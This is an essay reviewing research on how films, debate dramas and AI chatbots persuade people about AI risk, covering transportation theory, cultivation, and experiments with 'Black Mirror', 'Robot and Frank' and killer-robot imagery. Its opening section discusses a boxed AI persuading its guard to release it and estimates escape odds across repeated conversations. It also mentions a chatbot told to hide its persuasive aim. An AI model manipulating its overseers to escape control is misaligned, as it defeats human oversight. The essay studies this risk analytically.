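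The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies, which would not make a good scene. It wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made far more checkable claims. At human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Ava speaks at human speed and wins Caleb over with a few quiet sentences, so her advantage, if a real machine could have it, would have to come from something other than length and speed.

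Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A guard would need to tell the two apart, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest this may be difficult. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

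AI persuasion looks much weaker in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives an example from the 2026 American midterm elections, in which one campaign's chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they texted.

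A guard is an exception to this, since listening is part of the job. Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking, and an AI whose answers nobody reads would be safe but useless. The open conversation is therefore the closer comparison, though still a loose one. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, and changing one's mind about a policy in a survey has no consequences. The people in the open conversations with Velez and colleagues' chatbot had an opinion but no orders to hold out. Neither study put anyone in the position of a guard, who would know the machine's goal before it said anything, have instructions to refuse, and answer for the result.

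Some other experiments do warn people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points, and by 13.1 when a label told them it was an AI, which nearly all of them knew anyway. When they also saw its instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning of a few sentences also cut the change in political attitudes by about half.

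Warnings don't always help. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied AI conversations that weaken belief in conspiracy theories and found that telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was forbidden to use facts and arguments. The AI was arguing for the truth, so perhaps a warning protects people mainly against weaker cases. That would be ideal for a guard, but I wouldn't rely on it because listeners are so poor at noticing false claims.

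Having money at stake doesn't make people immune to an AI's persuasion either. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers whose earnings depended on their answers still followed an AI's misleading advice more than that of humans paid to mislead them. They followed it less as they learned it was unreliable. A guard could likewise learn to distrust an AI from its small lies, but it would be too late if a lie had already persuaded the guard to release it.

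Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That is reassuring about elections, but a boxed AI needs to persuade its guard only once to get out. If a guard has a 1% chance of giving in during any one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the AI has a 63% chance of getting out within a hundred conversations. If two guards have to agree, and each decides independently, the chance falls to about 1%. This second estimate is optimistic, since an argument that works on one guard may well work on the other. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others because he didn't have the time.

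## Theories of how a story or a staged debate changes belief

Someone guarding a boxed AI knows that it may try to persuade them, but a film viewer usually isn't expecting persuasion and so has no particular reason to resist it. Most theories of how stories change beliefs start from something like this difference but disagree about what happens next.

### Absorption

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define transportation as absorption in a story, with the reader's attention, feelings and mental images focused on its events. They suggest that absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with the story, experience its events a little as if they were their own, and give more weight to the views of characters they like.

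In their first experiment, 97 students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students then estimated how often such killings happen in the United States and in Ohio malls, choosing from eight options for each, and rated how absorbed they had been in the story. The more absorbed half gave higher estimates, by about half an option per question, or 0.4 SD.

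That is only a correlation, so in a later experiment Green and Brock tried to change absorption directly. Students read about a boy and his dog stranded and starving on an island of ice. Some read as they would for fun, and others had to look for words too hard for a fourth grader. On a 7-point scale of agreement with the story's implications about loyalty and friendship, students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50, those who looked for hard words averaged 4.65, and those who read as if for fun averaged 4.86. The story's effect on the students looking for hard words was therefore about 40% as large as its effect on the other readers. They were only slightly less absorbed, so the remaining effect isn't a serious problem for the theory, but stories may also change beliefs in other ways.

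The theory predicts that a film will have less effect on viewers who are distracted from it. Finding that distracted viewers changed their minds as much as absorbed ones would be evidence against the theory.

In 2000 Green and Brock thought that absorbed readers temporarily lose touch with facts about the real world, but Green has since revised this part of the theory. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes attention that rises and falls, and cites a study in which more absorbed viewers also thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel expect a story that contradicts a viewer's own experience to interrupt that absorption. A programmer who spends her days correcting an AI's mistakes might be less absorbed by a film about a flawless one.

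### How much stories change, and compared with what

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments with film, television and audio stories, covering 24,380 people. The stories moved beliefs towards their message by about 0.32 SD and attitudes by 0.28 SD, compared with seeing nothing or something unrelated. A shift of 0.32 SD would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above roughly 62% of it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, equivalent to 0.35 and 0.39 SD.

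These are respectable effects, but most of the experiments Rahmani and colleagues used were about health or prejudice, and effects tended to be smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories or online. Viewers can also check a story about vaccines or immigrants against people they know, but they can't check a story about superintelligence that way. Being unable to check might make them easier to persuade, or it might make them treat the story as fantasy.

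Stories appear to have a smaller advantage when they are compared with other kinds of message that have the same content. Across 14 such comparisons, Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference for any outcome. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that stories had a larger effect on attitudes and intentions, both immediately and later, but not on beliefs. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pools 25 studies and reports an overall advantage for stories of only r = 0.063, with significant effects for audio and video but not for print.

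Stories have no clear advantage in changing beliefs, such as how likely someone thinks an AI takeover is. A lecture covering the same arguments as *Writing Doom* might change a viewer's estimate just as much. But many people who would watch the film wouldn't sit through the lecture, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience.

### Borrowed experience

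Green and Brock also tested whether it matters that a story is invented. Half their readers saw the mall murder laid out as a newspaper report, and half saw it as a short story in a fiction magazine, with a note that any resemblance to real people was a coincidence. Both groups were equally absorbed and held much the same beliefs afterwards. About a third of the readers later got the label wrong or couldn't remember it, and the most common mistake across the studies was thinking the fiction was true. But murders in malls do happen, so this result may not carry over to stories about killer robots. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they compared fictional and factual stories.

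The political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave argue in *Synthetic Experiences* (2017) that scholars of international relations overrate the influence of academic books and may greatly underrate the influence of popular culture, including its influence on elites. Fiction can give people something like experience of events they never lived through. The editor of the journal that published the article explains in *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) that fictional narratives can both mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out.

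If this theory is right, fiction should matter most where people have little first-hand knowledge. Superintelligence is an extreme case because nobody has any, so officials should be susceptible too. A film's influence could also last, since viewers may remember its events after forgetting that they came from a film. The theory would look wrong if people who know a subject well picked up as much from a film as people who know nothing about it.

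In a related theory from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A film can provide an example even if viewers are neither absorbed in it nor confused about what is real. The theory predicts a fairly narrow effect. Someone who has just seen *Colossus* should think it likelier that an AI will seize nuclear missiles, but not that people will gradually come to depend on one. The effect should also fade with the memory. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, which is weak evidence that this theory is not the whole explanation.

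People can also judge an event less likely when they find it hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked some students to imagine catching a disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely than students who hadn't tried to imagine the disease. So when Max in *Writing Doom* admits that he can't say how the machine would win, some viewers may conclude that it wouldn't.

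### Years of the same plot

George Gerbner, who studied American television, argued in the 1970s that people who watch a lot of television for years gradually come to see the world as television shows it. He called this cultivation, and thought single programmes hardly mattered. Television showed far more violence than most viewers ever met, so he expected heavy viewers to overestimate their chance of meeting it. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan's 1997 meta-analysis found a small average correlation, about 0.09, between viewing and such beliefs, and some of it may reflect the kind of people who watch a lot of television rather than an effect of watching it.

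Later researchers began to study genres separately, because someone who watches only cookery programmes sees few murders. For science fiction, the theory's prediction depends on which portrayals the genre repeats. Most robot servants in popular films are loyal, so a strict cultivation theorist might expect fans to trust robots more than other people do. Some surveys do find that science-fiction viewers are more favourable to AI. The theory would fail if heavy and light viewers who were otherwise alike had the same beliefs about AI, whichever kind of story they watched.

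Helena Bilandzic and Rick Busselle combined cultivation with transportation in 2008. They suggested that each absorbing story has a small effect, and that viewers return to the same genre because they enjoy being absorbed.

### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky thinks films shouldn't change beliefs about AI, which is a separate question from whether they do. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first used that phrase in a 2003 talk and set out the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

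He starts by noting that storytellers aren't forecasters. He quotes Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That ending might be more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Correcting for this bias wouldn't be enough, Yudkowsky argues, because a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give a 30% chance to one weapon and 20% to another, but a storyteller has to put a particular weapon in the hero's hands. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot has ten details and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. People then refer to the whole set of details by a name like "the Matrix", as if it were one idea.

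He then asks where such an idea comes from. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose a scenario is so specific that its odds start at one to 2¹⁰⁰. It takes 98 bits of evidence to bring the odds to one to four, a 20% chance, and only seven more to make it 97% likely. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is considering that scenario without first having the evidence to single it out.

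The starting point also shapes the rest of the conversation. *The Matrix* makes people think about armies and a long struggle, and so about who will win, rather than about the many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on how people build it.

Finally, a film can affect people who don't believe it. Yudkowsky writes of *The Terminator*, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." When he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very smart AI, they reply "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as though the war had happened on some other planet.

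Most of Yudkowsky's reasoning seems logically sound, but his psychological claims are much weaker. He bases them on his own conversations and on priming research, a field in which several famous results have since failed to replicate.

A scenario can show that something is possible without being evidence that it is likely. *Colossus* is a good answer to the claim that a machine which does exactly what its makers asked couldn't be dangerous, because one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Bostrom's paperclip factory and Russell's coffee robot are also invented, and they are useful although nobody offers them as forecasts.

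This reply works only if the story is coherent. *The Terminator* also depicts time travel, which doesn't show that time travel is possible. The viewer has to judge for herself whether each step could happen, and if she is then persuaded, it is by the argument rather than the film. The film's contribution is getting her to consider the possibility, which matters but doesn't tell her whether to put the chance at 1% or 50%. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) make a similar distinction in *Envisioning AI futures* between what people can imagine and what they expect, and asked their interviewees about each separately.

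Yudkowsky objects that characters can be ignorant but an author can't say "I don't know". This applies less to a debate drama than to a thriller. In Suzy Shepherd's film, the character Max comes close to saying it on her behalf, and the writers try out several plots instead of living through one. But Shepherd still decided which possibilities they would discuss and which would sound silly.

### Films as things to talk with

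The sociologist William Gamson focused more on how people use media than on how media affect them. Vicsek and Pinter explain that he looked for "effects in use", meaning that a film doesn't determine what someone thinks but provides material to draw on in conversation, alongside personal experience and other people's opinions. In British focus groups on new technologies, Hughes and Kitzinger found in 2008 that people didn't use fiction mainly as a source of facts. They used it mostly as illustration or shorthand, such as saying "like the Matrix" instead of giving a long explanation.

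Yudkowsky noticed the same habit and thought it harmful. The two views are compatible, since people can knowingly use a film as shorthand and still bring up marching robots they never meant to discuss.

This account predicts that people will talk about a film even if they don't believe it or haven't seen it, since its images also spread through memes and stock photographs. Experimenters therefore can't treat someone who has never watched *The Terminator* as truly unexposed to it. A debate drama should be especially good material for conversation, because it provides arguments as well as images. After watching *Writing Doom*, a viewer could use the story of the five-year-old heir in conversation without having changed any of her own estimates. The account would be weakened if viewers rarely mentioned the drama afterwards, or if only those it had convinced did.

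### Answering the other side

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it mentions them. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports a 1999 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe that compares the two. Across 42 studies, two-sided messages that refuted the objections they raised were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, two-sided messages that left the objections unrefuted were less persuasive, with a correlation of −0.05.

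Both effects are small. If half of all listeners ended up convinced, an effect of 0.08 would mean that the message convinced about 54% of those who heard the objections refuted and 46% of those who heard only one side. If the objections were left unanswered, the figures would be 47.5% and 52.5%.

A listener who already has an objection in mind may think a speaker who doesn't mention it is uninformed or evasive. Answering the objection can make the speaker more credible, and gives the listener a reply to use when it comes up again. Raising an objection without answering it only gives the audience a reason to disagree.

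O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 studies of mentioning the other side and got a correlation of −0.002. This is the average of a small gain and a small loss, so it doesn't show that mentioning the other side makes no difference. More seriously, they estimate that the result of a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. They looked at 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to use vivid language, and for 28 of them a new study could plausibly go either way, so someone writing a debate drama can't count on those 28 to persuade.

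*Writing Doom* refutes the objections it raises, except for the counterarguments that Max mentions without explaining. Viewers who never hear those counterarguments probably can't be persuaded by them.

Hearing an objection refuted might also make people more resistant to it later. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) traces research on resistance to persuasion to William McGuire's work on "inoculation" in the 1960s, in which meeting a weak version of an opposing argument made people better able to resist a later appeal. A viewer who has watched Max refute Jerry's objections might likewise dismiss a much better case for optimism because it sounds like Jerry. Researchers could test this by showing people the film and, a week later, a good talk by an optimistic expert, then comparing them with people who heard only the talk.

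*Doomers* and *Oversight* are harder to classify because they leave the dispute open. The studies compared messages in which one speaker wanted the audience to accept something, and a play with no verdict has no such speaker. A more relevant finding may be that, in 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion persuaded more than messages that left the audience to work it out, with a correlation of about 0.10. If a playwright wants to persuade the audience, an open ending should therefore make the play somewhat less persuasive.

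Research on arguments and research on stories also lead to different predictions about bad arguments. People who think hard about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its reasoning, while absorbed people, according to Green and Brock, are less likely to stop and object. Viewers of a debate drama are meant to be absorbed and to think hard at the same time, and Jerry raises some of the objections for them. Researchers could film the scene about the five-year-old twice, once with a sound argument and once with an obviously flawed one. If both versions changed viewers' minds equally, viewers were probably responding more to the characters than to the reasons.

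These theories can all be partly true, and they often concern different outcomes. The table applies them to a viewer who watches one debate drama in which the character warning about AI is likeable and answers most objections.

| Theory | What it predicts for her | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | The more absorbed she is, the closer she moves to the views of the characters she likes | Distracted viewers change their minds as much as absorbed ones |
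| Cultivation | Almost no change, because her beliefs depend on years of viewing | Heavy and light viewers of a genre, otherwise alike, believe the same things |
| Vivid examples | She thinks the particular disaster described is likelier, especially soon afterwards | Her estimates rise just as much for dangers nobody mentioned |
| Synthetic experience | She remembers parts of the plot as things she knows about AI, and more so if she knows little about it | Specialists pick up as much from the drama as beginners |
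| Material for conversation | She borrows its characters and analogies in arguments, whether or not her own views change | She never mentions it, or only convinced viewers do |
| Two-sided messages | She moves slightly towards the side that answers objections, and resists those objections better later | A version that leaves out the objections works just as well |

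## Experiments with films, images and stories

A researcher can test whether a drama has any of these effects by randomly assigning people to watch it or not. The two groups should then be alike in age, politics and taste in films, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger.

Suppose everyone then rates their worry about AI from 0 to 100, with viewers averaging 54 and non-viewers 50. If the SD is 20, so that roughly two thirds of answers fall within 20 points of the average, the effect size is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 SD. A randomly chosen viewer would be more worried than a randomly chosen non-viewer about 56% of the time. If people's answers were more alike, with an SD of 8, the same four-point difference would be an effect of 0.5 SD, and the viewer would be more worried about 64% of the time.

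Small effects are hard to detect without a lot of people. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) by that standard, they need about 400 people in each group. With 28 in each group, they would have the same chance only for effects of about 0.75 SD or larger. So a small experiment that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real effect.

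### Labels and pictures

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Opponents say the campaigners are exploiting fears that come from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a 2018 paper and summarised the results on the website Good Authority.

Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, sometimes calling them "killer robots". Everyone also reported which Hollywood films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample did this before the questions about weapons, to bring the films to mind, and the other half afterwards.

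Neither the label nor the list of films made a significant difference. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found no effect of the label. Support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not the question used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. With about 500 people in each half, the 2018 experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 SD, but it could easily have missed one of 0.1 SD.

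The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if they had gone through the list of films first. The first difference is only a correlation, so heavy viewers may oppose the weapons for some other reason. The second comes from a randomized experiment, because chance decided which heavy viewers saw the list first, but it involves few people. If one respondent in ten was a heavy viewer, each group had only about 50 of them, and the study could reliably detect only effects above 0.5 SD. Effects that reach significance in such small groups often turn out smaller in replications.

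Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons because of legitimate worries about the weapons themselves, and note that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Their evidence that the label isn't responsible is fairly good, but their evidence about films is weaker, because a list of titles adds very little to what people in both halves had already seen. If the *Terminator* films had made the whole country warier, the experiment would have found no difference between the halves. People might also have picked up a fear from a film without remembering where it came from.

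*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, which used pictures in a survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. All of them read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements and some read neither. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned them to see no picture, an Amazon speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking real robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous AI in a Marvel film). Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

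| Statement | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Frightening | 2.41 |

The hopeful and frightening statements differed significantly in their effects, by 0.17 SD, but neither differed significantly from reading nothing. Each seems to have moved people by about 0.1 SD, which this study was too small to detect reliably. The statements were also only a sentence long, but Obozintsev had students read a whole article about AI, with a hopeful theme, a frightening theme or both, and also found almost no effect. The only change was that the article with both themes made readers feel more positive.

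Bingaman and colleagues found that pictures of film villains did not reduce support for AI by themselves. Differences as large as those between the picture groups would turn up by chance about one time in four. But the pictures seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening statement, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the Amazon speaker with the hopeful one.

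That gap of nearly half a point is probably an overestimate, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, each with only about 120 people. Even if nothing had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would typically be about 0.3 points apart. The combined effect is significant overall, so the gap probably isn't all luck.

This result may still be the most relevant one for films, because films combine pictures with a story about what the pictures mean. A Terminator's metal skull doesn't imply any particular view on public funding for AI research. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have been familiar enough with the images, or may not have been sure what they implied, until they read a sentence explaining them.

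### Whole films and clips

A few experimenters have used actual films. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two complete, little-known films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man who says he has built a time machine. Another science-fiction film was a sensible comparison, since any difference would then be due to the robot rather than to the genre or to watching a film for 90 minutes. The two films were also almost equally absorbing, at 5.18 and 5.21 on a 7-point scale.

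The students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what robots might do for old people, scoring a full point higher on a 5-point scale. About 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. But the film had no significant effect on whether students would want such a robot for themselves or their relatives. They were 0.16 points more willing straight after the film and 0.12 points two weeks later.

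With so few people, the true effect on willingness straight after the film could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7 points, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether the film made people want a robot. Appel and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted better with their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so these two relationships are correlations, and students who already liked the idea of care robots may have found them easier to picture. Appel and colleagues also point out that a clear idea of a technology can put people off it.

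The measure of clarity also slightly favors the film. One statement students rated was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and anyone who has just watched a robot do those chores for an hour and a half should agree. The students also watched in groups of 5 to 18, so one person laughing at the robot could have influenced the others.

*Robot and Frank* would have been a good film for asking viewers about alignment. The robot's purpose is to keep Frank healthy, and it helps him plan burglaries because having a project is good for him. It does what it was built to do in a way that would horrify its makers. But the questionnaire covered only care for the elderly. The film also portrays the robot fondly, and Appel and colleagues expect that a story in which technology punishes human arrogance might have a more negative effect.

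Appel and colleagues mention two earlier studies relevant to how much a film's setting matters. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about the same robot. In the other, published in 2014, David Rapp and colleagues found that readers used information from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories in ordinary settings. People might therefore learn less from a film about superintelligence than from an equally absorbing film about a hospital.

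The psychologist Andrew Brandt used a much darker story in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, showing students parts of "White Christmas", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, a company copies a person's mind and puts the copy in charge of that person's smart home. The copy refuses to work, so a trainer leaves it alone with nothing to see or do, for days and then for weeks, until it gives in. The story resembles debate dramas in which a person argues with a machine, except that here the person wins by torturing it.

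The students were randomly assigned to three groups. One group watched about four and a half minutes, in which the copy learns what it is, and another also saw the training. The third watched all 12 minutes, including scenes in which the copy runs the house. Students who saw everything felt more concern for the copy than those who saw only the beginning. But Brandt found no clear difference between the groups in their views on whether sentient AI would be good for humanity, whether people should be able to own it and whether it deserves not to be treated cruelly. The groups also gave similar estimates of the chance that sentient AI will ever exist, but men's estimates averaged 74% and women's 57%.

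Every group saw part of the episode, so Brandt had no comparison group to show whether the first four minutes had already changed people's minds about sentient AI. The final sample was only 102 people, because 67 of the original 169 didn't finish the survey. If some viewers quit because the longer clips upset them, the people left in those groups were no longer comparable with the other groups.

Viewers can feel sorry for one machine without changing their opinion of machines in general. A film that makes viewers fear one AI might have an equally narrow effect.

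### Dystopias that aren't about AI

Political scientists have run better experiments on fiction about bad governments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three, with 272, 406 and 293 people. The main groups read passages from the *Hunger Games* novels, in which an oppressive government makes teenagers fight to the death on television, and watched clips from the films. The comparison groups answered the questions without reading or watching anything. One group in the first experiment got *Divergent*, another series about teenagers who rebel, to check whether the results depended on one story.

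Participants then rated how justifiable various actions are if a government seems unjust, on a slider from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating for violent protest from 21 to 27 out of 100 and for armed rebellion from 20 to 27. Approval of peaceful civil disobedience was already above 70 and didn't rise.

Calvert Jones and Celia Paris wrote in Good Authority that both stories in the first experiment increased support for violent political action by about eight percentage points. That figure is the change in the average slider position, not the share of people who became supporters of violence. Nearly everyone could have moved slightly, and most people still thought that violence was rarely justified.

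The statistical tests were also fairly lenient. Because Jones and Paris had predicted the direction of the change, they counted only differences in that direction, which makes it easier to reach significance. The combined results for violence would pass a stricter test, but several from the individual experiments would not. In the third experiment, the students who saw *The Hunger Games* scored about five points higher on violent protest and armed rebellion than those who saw nothing, but neither difference was significant even by the lenient test. They also scored higher than a group that had read and watched news about real protests in Thailand, by seven points for violent protest, so the fictional rebellion may have had more effect than the news.

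Jones and Paris found no sign that dystopian stories make viewers distrust politicians, although many people expect them to. Trust in politicians averaged 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it. The stories did change what people thought was permissible, which a survey only about trust would have missed. AI films might similarly have their main effect on attitudes that researchers aren't measuring. A viewer of *Terminator 2* might leave with the same opinion of AI but be more accepting of the heroes blowing up a company's laboratory. This is speculation, as nobody has asked viewers about it.

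Many participants already knew *The Hunger Games*, just as most people already know the Terminator. The clips and passages raised approval of violence by about two points among newcomers and about eight among people who knew the series. With groups of this size, the difference could be chance. But it fits Young and Carpenter's finding that reminding people of films had the most effect on those who had watched many, and it goes against the idea that a story has its full effect the first time.

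### Stories in which the reader is the main character

In the newest experiments, participants write the story themselves, with help from an AI. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks people about their lives and then writes the opening of a story in which something goes wrong for them. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes, and when they pause, the program suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. Across two experiments, they accepted about one in six of its 23,496 suggestions.

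The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. In the story, the participant needs a specialist but can't get an appointment for 14 months because the government has cut the grants that train specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites, which can stop card payments and navigation. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story or scenario on the same subject, taken from experts or earlier studies, and the other used the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers preregistered both experiments, publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand so they couldn't pick out whichever results looked best.

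| Effect of the As-If Machine, in SD | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

People found it much easier to imagine either danger affecting their own lives, and the increase was almost the same in both experiments. But their views on policy changed substantially only for satellites.

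Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions on science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and people's general politics predicted their views on it better than their views on satellite security. In the first experiment, the program also changed the attitudes of people who said they knew little about science funding, but hardly changed anyone else's. This explanation seems plausible, but the researchers also asked two policy questions in the first experiment and seven in the second, and a better set of questions can make the same change in opinion look larger in standard deviations. The ready-made story about science funding, in which a new treatment cures a girl's cancer, is also about the benefits of research, while the program's story is about the harm of cuts.

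If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right, it's hard to guess how much a story about superintelligence would change people's views. Most people have probably thought no more about licences for large AI models than about satellite security. But AI is constantly in the news, so people may already have opinions about AI companies that carry over to any AI policy.

Some participants found details implausible, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". These complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where people changed their minds more, so readers may find a story far-fetched and still respond to it. Others said that writing about their own troubles distracted them from the policy. This accounted for about 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment. A film about one family fleeing robots might have the same drawback, since viewers can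 care about the family without thinking about what would have prevented the danger.

The participants answered the questions immediately after writing, so nobody knows whether the effects last. Writing about your own life is different from watching someone else's story, so these results are weak evidence of what a passive audience would do. The program's effects didn't depend on whether people liked AI, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to try the program with stories about AI.

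### What the AI experiments left out

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to watch a film or a debate drama about superintelligence. The closest studies used a label, a list of titles, a few stills, a film about a friendly care robot and 12 minutes of *Black Mirror*. The table shows their results for the four things a drama might change: what people can picture, what they think is likely, how they feel and what they support. A dash means there is no result to report.

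| What people saw | Picture | Likelihood | Feelings | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" label and list of films | – | – | – | No change, except among heavy science-fiction viewers |
| Stills of film villains | – | – | – | No change, unless a frightening sentence came with them |
| *Robot and Frank* | Clearer, even two weeks later | – | – | No detectable change in willingness to use a care robot |
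| Clips from *Black Mirror* | – | No change | More concern for the AI | No change in views on owning it or how to treat it |

Only the *Black Mirror* study asked participants how likely something was, and its question was about sentient AI, which could exist without being powerful or dangerous. None of the studies measured whether participants believed people could switch off or correct a machine smarter than themselves, which is the belief *Writing Doom* spends most of its time trying to change.

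Most of these experiments are also older than ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people a picture of Siri in March 2020, Siri was typical of the AI most people had used. More than a billion people now use systems that can hold a conversation and write software. They can compare a film with their own experience of AI, which could make *Colossus* look either more dated or more believable.

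Newer experiments on AI mostly use text. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) includes an experiment in which 254 adults read about Corion, an invented assistant that either acts on its own initiative or doesn't. The researchers measured how threatened readers felt and whether they supported bans on advanced AI. A film experiment would need similar measures, but Corion does calculations and summarises information, and the story doesn't involve an escape from human control. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, one group read articles about severe risks from AI, partly to check that a single session could have any effect.

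Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, offer one reason for the gap. They think experimental scientists avoid studying imagined technologies because it is hard to be sure that people would react to the real thing as they do to a simulation. They recommend studying these technologies anyway, with more immersive simulations and some limits on which ones to study. The problem applies less to research on films, because researchers can show people *Writing Doom* itself to measure its effects, whereas they would have to simulate a superintelligence to study how people would treat a real one.

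If the film changed beliefs by 0.32 SD, the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for screen and audio stories, researchers would need about 150 people who watched it and 150 who watched something unrelated. To test whether the film works better than a plain talk with the same arguments, they would need about 1,600 people in each group if the difference were 0.1 SD. They would need more if they wanted to ask again two weeks later, since some people wouldn't come back.

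## Experiments with risk arguments, and audiences polled at live debates

Much of the dialogue in *Writing Doom* would also work as an article or a lecture. Experiments with written warnings about AI have involved many more people than experiments with AI films, and the organisers of two live events polled their audiences before and after the arguments.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

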